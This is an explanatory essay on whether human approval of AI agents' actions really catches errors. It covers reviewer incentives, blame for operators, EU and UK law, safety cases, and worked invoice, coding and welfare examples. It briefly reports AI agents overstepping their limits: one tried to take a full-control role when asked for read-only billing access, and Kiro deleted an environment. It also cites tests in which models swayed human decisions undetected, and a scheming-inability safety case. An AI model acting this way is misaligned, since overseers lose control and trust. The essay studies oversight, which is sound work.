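During a halt, the agent stops making the payments that depend on the clerk's approval, and staff enter them by hand from company records. The company rechecks the previous month's approvals, starting with the largest, while it may still be able to recover the money. If the cause was a long queue or pressure to pay quickly, replacing the clerk will not solve the problem. The agent resumes these payments only after the company has dealt with the cause and the clerk has missed fewer than five of a new set of 20 planted errors.

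## Giving the reviewer real authority and meeting the law

A clerk can notice that a payment is going to the wrong account and approve it anyway. Clearer prompts and fewer requests do not prevent this, because the clerk already has the facts. The clerk's choice depends on how much refusing would hurt them and whether it would stop the payment.

### Why a reviewer approves an error they can see

Suppose the company judges its clerk by how many invoices it pays on time. The clerk loses 20 dollars of bonus for each good payment they hold up, and expects to lose 400 dollars for each harmful one that someone traces back to them. In the earlier threshold example, a false refusal cost the company 5 dollars and a missed harm cost it 2,000, so the company wants a refusal whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.25%, but the clerk gains from refusing only when that chance exceeds about 5%.

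When one proposal in 1,000 was harmful, the company's preferred threshold caught about 64% of harmful proposals, while the clerk's would catch about 10%. With the same skill and the same screen, review at the clerk's threshold would reduce risk by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2.8. Cigna's monthly scorecards on its doctors' speed would also have encouraged them to let more proposals through.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and rewarding careful oversight instead. They would also separate roles so that reviewers do not benefit from what they approve. For instance, a sales manager who earns commission on a contract should not decide whether to approve a discount an agent proposes for it. They warn that collecting data on how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. A company that punishes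 clerks for every planted error they miss gives them a reason to refuse far too much.

A refusal also has to be hard to bypass. If the agent can resubmit the same payment with a new explanation until the clerk gives in, or a manager can release it without looking at the evidence, the clerk will learn that refusing only causes delay. The clerk needs the power to hold a payment while asking a question, and to stop the agent if several proposals look wrong. Someone outside the payments team can check whether refusals are being bypassed by following the last 50 to find out how many of those payments went out later, who released them and what that person checked.

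### Blame without control

A reviewer with little power may still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing and switched off emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

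The same happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said Uber was probably not at fault, and that he would not rule out charges against the safety driver. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash.

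Elish does not claim that these operators made no mistakes. She chose a few prominent accidents and studied public blame, mainly in America, so her cases do not show how often courts or employers blame the wrong person. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 overdosed patients in the 1980s, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard about the accidents, and the technicians had no way to see the fault.

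Per-action approval makes it especially easy to blame the operator, because the log lists the clerk's name beside every payment but not who set the clerk's workload and deadlines or designed the prompt. A company can therefore benefit from having an approver even if that person catches nothing. It may also prefer not to measure the catch rate, since a low one would show that the company was at fault. To counter this, the company can make a named executive responsible for the catch rate and the workload before the agent starts, so that the clerk answers only for errors they had the time and evidence to recognise.

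### Policies that assume oversight works

Governments often rely on human reviewers without evidence that they catch errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and related documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and the other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

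Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Read literally, a restriction on fully automated decisions stops applying as soon as a person signs off. Letting people override an algorithm can make decisions worse. American judges often overruled an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The usual requirements for "meaningful" oversight, such as explanations and instructions to verify, are also less effective than they sound.

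These policies can also make a poor system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

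Some regulators suggest that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as automated. This would be a bad rule for the invoice agent. If the clerk reviews 800 proposals a month and eight are harmful, a minimum refusal rate of 5% would force the clerk to refuse 40, including at least 32 good payments.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would then test whether they can. Members of the public would try the task in a laboratory, followed by the officials who would do it at work. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it. The agency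 would also have to publish its justification, win approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

The evidence supports this demand for proof better than it supports the general claim that oversight fails. Green mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other research concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer has no record of the right answer. A clerk who compares two account numbers has an easier task, but the company would still have to show that the clerk compares them.

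### When a human decision matters for other reasons

Having a person decide has benefits besides catching errors. Suppose an agent recommends that a delivery company dismiss a driver for repeated lateness, but he was late because the company's app sent him to the wrong depot. A manager who listens to him can consider this fact, which the data left out. Even if the manager seldom finds such a fact, the driver can contest the decision and someone has to answer for it. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way.

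Dignity is another reason. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them, and accepts that some decisions need a person to judge individual circumstances. These reasons matter much more for dismissing a driver than for matching an invoice with an order.

But they do not justify a lower standard of alignment. An agent that recommends unfair dismissals does as much damage if a courteous manager approves them all. A nominal signature does not serve these other purposes either, since the driver gains nothing from a manager who has not read his explanation or cannot change the outcome. A right to review after the decision is weaker still because, as Green notes, the person has to know about it and pursue it after the harm has begun.

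### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually qualify, while one that only pays invoices probably would not. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

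- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not set a catch rate or require approval before every action. It requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias, not that they resist it.

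Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume that an organisational chart documents their oversight. But a chart cannot show whether a junior employee's refusal would stand if a senior manager complained.

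Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The policing exemption matters because wrongful arrest is one of the gravest risks of a false match. In the Detroit case that Green describes, police arrested a man based on a match that was clearly wrong.

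Even a process that satisfies a requirement for two reviewers may confirm many wrong matches. Detroit's police chief said the city's system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it produces 100 matches, four of them correct, and two officers each accept all the correct ones and reject 80% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, about four wrong matches pass both checks, so roughly half of the confirmed matches are wrong. If the second officer instead catches only half of the wrong matches the first let through, about ten pass, and about 70% of the confirmed matches are wrong.

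These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* both give the new dates.

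### Decisions by machine alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, already applies to some of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It would cover the driver's dismissal but not usually a payment to a company.

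This gives employers a reason to add a reviewer, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the restriction. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent sham reviews. Green reports that their guidance requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and that the UK regulator says Article 22 still applies when a reviewer only rubber-stamps a decision. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must weigh all the relevant information.

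Courts have also looked beyond formal human approval to how decisions were made. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A loan officer's final approval therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

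Both rulings came after Green's survey and partly answer the objection that any signature is enough. But they concern whether a person really took part in the decision, and neither sets a minimum rate for catching errors. A manager could read every file carefully, sometimes overrule the agent, and still miss most unfair dismissals.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes a similar test into the statute itself. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful" by a number either, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act allows more solely automated decisions than before, but people affected by significant ones must be able to contest them and obtain human intervention.

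### Singapore's framework for agents

European law mostly concerns decisions about people, whereas Singapore has issued a framework specifically for AI agents. According to an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), Singapore asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. For the invoice agent, these might be a very large payment, deleting records, a sudden burst of payments and any bill above the clerk's chosen limit.

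The reviewer must therefore be able to refuse an action before it happens. A related Singaporean case study of the OpenClaw agent also recommends keeping emergency stops on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. The four triggers that require the agent to ask for approval don't specify how often the reviewer must be right.

Bengio and colleagues expect approval of every action to become impossible as agents take on longer tasks. They favour relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. A company that relaxes approval needs evidence of reliability from audits or planted errors, not just a long run of approvals.

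### Complying and protecting

A company could train its clerk about automation bias, provide buttons to refuse and stop, and keep every log, and still have a clerk who catches only 10% of harmful proposals. Those measures would help show compliance, but the remaining risk would be almost as high as with no reviewer. The company has to test each requirement in use to find out whether the clerk protects anyone.

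| What the rules ask for | What a compliance file may contain | What would show protection |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A training certificate | The catch rate for each important kind of planted error |
| Awareness of automation bias | A slide in the training course | Refusal of planted errors that come with a confident explanation |
| Authority to override | A "refuse" button and a job description | Past refusals that held, without a penalty for the clerk |
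| Power to stop the system | A documented stop procedure | An unannounced drill that stops the agent before the next payment |
| Two separate verifications | Two signatures | Two answers recorded independently, and the share of errors that both people missed |
| Meaningful involvement | A log of approvals | Decisions that change when the evidence changes |

A measure can also protect workers well without complying with the law. An automated check might catch more unfair dismissals than a manager does, but replacing the manager with it could make the decision solely automated under the GDPR. The company would then need either an exception, with the safeguards that come with it, or a person with real power over the outcome. It could keep both the check and the manager, using the check to find likely errors and having the manager hear the driver and decide.

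The tests in the right-hand column also help the reviewer. If a harmful payment gets through, the company will have a record of the clerk's workload, the results of earlier tests and what happened to past refusals. An investigator could then judge whether the clerk ignored a clear warning or had no realistic chance of stopping the payment.

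## Deciding whether approval is enough to deploy

After testing its gate, its permission prompts and its clerk, a company should decide separately for each kind of action whether the agent can start work, because a clerk may reliably catch duplicate invoices and still miss forged ones. Where approval does not work, the company has to restrict what the agent can do unless the agent is reliable enough to act without a reviewer.

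### Seven conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four things a person needs to reduce the risk from an AI system. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, which a clerk lacks if the "refuse" button does nothing. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including how to prevent the harm. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

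Per-action approval requires all of these, and it also depends on the evidence, the agent and the harm. Approval can substitute for some of an agent's reliability only if every condition in this table holds.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs, in Sterz and colleagues' terms | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The action waits for approval | Causal power | Move the gate outside the agent, or count the action as unreviewed |
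| The harm is visible in what the prompt shows | Epistemic access | Narrow the agent's permissions, or hold the result for inspection |
| The reviewer is able, free and willing to refuse | All four | Change the reviewer's training, targets or authority |
| The volume fits the reviewer's attention | Self-control and epistemic access | Put an automated check first, or have the agent do less |
| The company has measured the catch rate on realistic cases | – | Assume a catch rate of zero |
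| The agent is not selecting for the reviewer's errors | – | Stop training it on approvals, and remove actions that attackers would exploit |
| Those affected can survive a missed error | – | Delay the action and make it reversible, or do not deploy |

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and don't say how much a given use requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, evaluates effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A deployer can apply this standard by measuring the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch and setting a limit on the remaining harm.

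*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their organisation.

Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, a clerk who lacks any of the three is not responsible, even if the log shows their approval. People may sense when they lack these conditions. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured what people felt, so it does not show that powerless reviewers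 miss more errors.

Sterz and colleagues also warn that accountability can backfire. A reviewer who has to file a report after every refusal may approve a doubtful action because they cannot explain what is wrong with it. A company can reduce this pressure by asking for equally detailed reasons for approving a high-risk payment.

### Writing the claim as a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set the acceptable level of risk, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

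Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers had traditionally shown that they followed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that this practice did not encourage developers to assess safety as a whole. A company makes the same mistake if it defends its AI agent by showing that a clerk approved every payment. It has to show how much harm remains after the clerk's review.

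Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as defensible arguments, and one way to test whether an argument is defensible is to have outsiders attack it.

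In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One of its premises was that normal oversight would stop a misaligned model unless it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had asserted this without demonstrating it. DeepMind had not specified the reviewers' roles, what they could approve or how quickly they could intervene.

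Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent disasters even when no one was trying to evade it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In DeepMind's tests, models could sway human decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They praised its unusually clear argument. They recommended that developers identify the weakest parts of a case, say what evidence would overturn it, and list the changes that would invalidate it.

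### The invoice and email agent

Suppose staff hand-check the 10,000 proposals the invoice agent makes in a month and find ten harmful ones. The company can tolerate one harmful action a month. It plans to have the clerk review the 40 riskiest proposals each day, which would include eight of the ten harmful ones.

In a test, the clerk refused 27 of 30 planted errors, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 24%. At that rate, about 1.9 of the eight harmful proposals the clerk reviews each month would be approved. Adding the two that nobody reviews gives 3.9, almost four times the limit. Approval would then reduce the number of harmful actions by a factor of 2.6, which is less than the factor of 10 this agent needs to meet the limit.

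Six of the eight harmful proposals each month are payments to new or changed accounts. Fraudsters can adapt these to whatever the clerk checks, so the clerk's test result may not apply to them. The company therefore narrows the agent's permissions, and staff enter all 300 monthly payments to new or changed accounts by hand from company records, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The clerk now reviews 25 requests a day, including any email that does not follow a fixed template. These requests contain two harmful proposals a month, and about one every two months would get through.

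The two harmful proposals that nobody reviews are payments of less than 200 dollars to accounts the company has used before. They cost at most 400 dollars a month, so the company decides to treat them as a running cost and not count them toward its limit of one harmful action. The reliability required of the AI drops about fourfold for actions the clerk reviews and stays the same for the others.

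For the actions that the clerk still reviews, the safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | What the company claims | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Less than one harmful action a month gets past the clerk | A decision by the finance director | The harm could cost more than expected |
| Scope | This version of the agent, 25 requests a day, no new or changed accounts | The gate's settings | A model update could introduce new errors |
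| Argument: the action waits | Nothing takes effect without approval | Failed attempts to pay from a dummy account | The agent could find an untested route |
| Argument: the clerk refuses harm | The catch rate is at least 76% | 27 of 30 planted errors refused | Real errors could be harder to see |
| Argument: harm is rare (weakest link) | The agent makes about two harmful proposals a month | One month of checking by hand | Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate |
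| Argument: errors are not selected | Nobody trains the agent on the clerk's approvals | A written statement from the developer | Training on other people's ratings could have a similar effect |
| Argument: the company survives a miss | No payment exceeds 5,000 dollars | A limit set at the bank | The agent could repeat the same error many times |

Two cases in a month are consistent with a true average of up to 6.3 a month. If the clerk missed 24% of those, 1.5 harmful actions a month would take effect, which exceeds the limit. If staff checked proposals by hand for three months and found six cases, the highest plausible average would fall to 3.9 a month, and the clerk would miss about 0.9 of those. These estimates use the worst plausible value for both the agent and the clerk, which is cautious, but the company could still show that it meets its limit by extending the trial to three months.

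### A coding agent with access to production systems

Suppose a coding agent that works on production systems, the ones customers use, would cause one serious failure a month if nothing stopped it, and the company can accept one every five years. The company therefore needs to cut serious failures 60-fold. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and assumes that an undo procedure makes nine in ten of the remaining failures minor.

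| Safeguard | Serious failures a year | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | None |
| Permission prompts answered by a programmer | 10.4 | 1.16-fold |
| Automated check | 1.3 | 9-fold |
| Automated check and permission prompts | 1.25 | 9.6-fold |
| Automated check and undo | 0.13 | 91-fold |

Permission prompts alone barely reduce how reliably aligned an AI must be before it is deployed. The programmer who answers them also wants to finish the task, which Sterz and colleagues would call a role conflict.

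Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Without an undo procedure, this company would meet its limit only if the reviewer refused about 85% of the dangerous actions that the automated check allowed. The testers refused about 5%. An engineer who sets aside time to review one planned change should do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, but Anthropic has not published what share of dangerous actions this kind of review catches. Such review is a sensible extra precaution, but it does not justify using a less reliable agent.

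The undo procedure has to work without the agent's help. The agent could prepare changes on a copy of the system. A separate program could then back up the real system, apply each change to a few customers first, and restore the old version if errors increased. The agent would have no permission to delete databases or backups. It would also have no access to secrets, because nobody can undo a leak.

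This arrangement still depends on clear instructions. In Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, the check missed 81% of unauthorised actions. At that miss rate, the company would have about one serious failure a year even with the undo procedure.

Narrower permissions can prevent damage that neither a person nor an automated check notices. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent asked to set up read-only billing access tried to use a role with full control of the account. The automated check stopped it, but if the agent had lacked the power to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if both a person and the check had approved it.

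An AWS outage whose cause is disputed supports the same remedy. The Financial Times reported, according to GeekWire, that an AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon also said the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. On either account, stricter limits on what Kiro could change would have addressed the problem directly.

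### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail website, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon told Fortune that it does not require this (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Its own statement also calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools false.

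*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which an Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. The phrase could refer to extra steps other than senior approval, or to a plan that Amazon did not adopt. The sign-off rule is therefore still unconfirmed, and nobody has published results showing whether it works.

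Such a rule would give a company more capable reviewers but might overload them. In He and colleagues' study of a different company, active developers submitted about 44 code changes a month. If 20 engineers worked at that pace and five senior colleagues approved everything, each senior would receive about nine changes a day, which would take over two hours to review at 15 minutes per change. The company could reduce the load by requiring sign-off only for changes that are hard to reverse.

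Amazon says only one of the outages involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have known the wiki was outdated, but one who relied on the same page would have approved the change. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider impact than it should have. Limiting that impact would help no matter who made or approved the mistake.

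### An AI that recommends refusing welfare benefits

Suppose a welfare agency's AI recommends refusing 1,000 claims a month, and 50 of those claimants are entitled to the benefit. A caseworker has to approve each refusal, and the agency will accept at most five wrongful refusals a month. The caseworkers therefore need to catch at least 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on the use of AI in policing, explains why this is difficult. When a narrow tool does a limited job, a person can judge whether its output makes sense in a wider context. When a general-purpose AI does the analysis, reviewers can spot an error only if they already know the right analysis or work it out themselves. For example, the agency's AI might mistake a one-off gift for regular income and conclude that a claimant earns too much. Its summary would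 look consistent, and a caseworker would find the mistake only by reading the bank statements.

If caseworkers who read only the summaries catch half of the errors, 25 eligible people a month lose their benefit. If they read every file, at 30 minutes each, they spend 500 hours a month on work the AI was supposed to save. The paper calls it incoherent to promise both the full productivity gain and human judgement over the same work.

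That criticism applies to the refusals but not necessarily to the other 4,000 claims. The agency could use the AI to speed up payments to people who clearly qualify, and have caseworkers decide the doubtful claims from the file without seeing the AI's recommendation. The agency would also need a separate limit on wrongly granted claims, because they cost public money and claimants may struggle to repay it.

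The agency might reply that people make mistakes too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments, in which a developer shows that a system is no worse than a baseline. If caseworkers without AI wrongly refused 40 people a month, 25 would be an improvement. This is a serious argument, but the agency would have to measure both figures on the same files.

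It would also have to compare who suffers the errors. Barrett and colleagues note that copies of one AI share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they can fail in the same way. All 25 wrongful refusals might fall on people with irregular incomes, whereas the mistakes of many caseworkers might be more evenly spread.

Appeals come too late for a claimant who cannot pay the rent in the meantime. The agency could limit the harm from a wrong refusal by telling claimants when a refusal is proposed and paying them provisionally until a caseworker has heard their side. It should hold the AI to the same alignment standard as it would without human approval until it has taken these steps and measured how many wrong refusals its caseworkers catch. If the agency cannot fund provisional payments or enough caseworker time for each file, it should not use the AI to recommend refusals.
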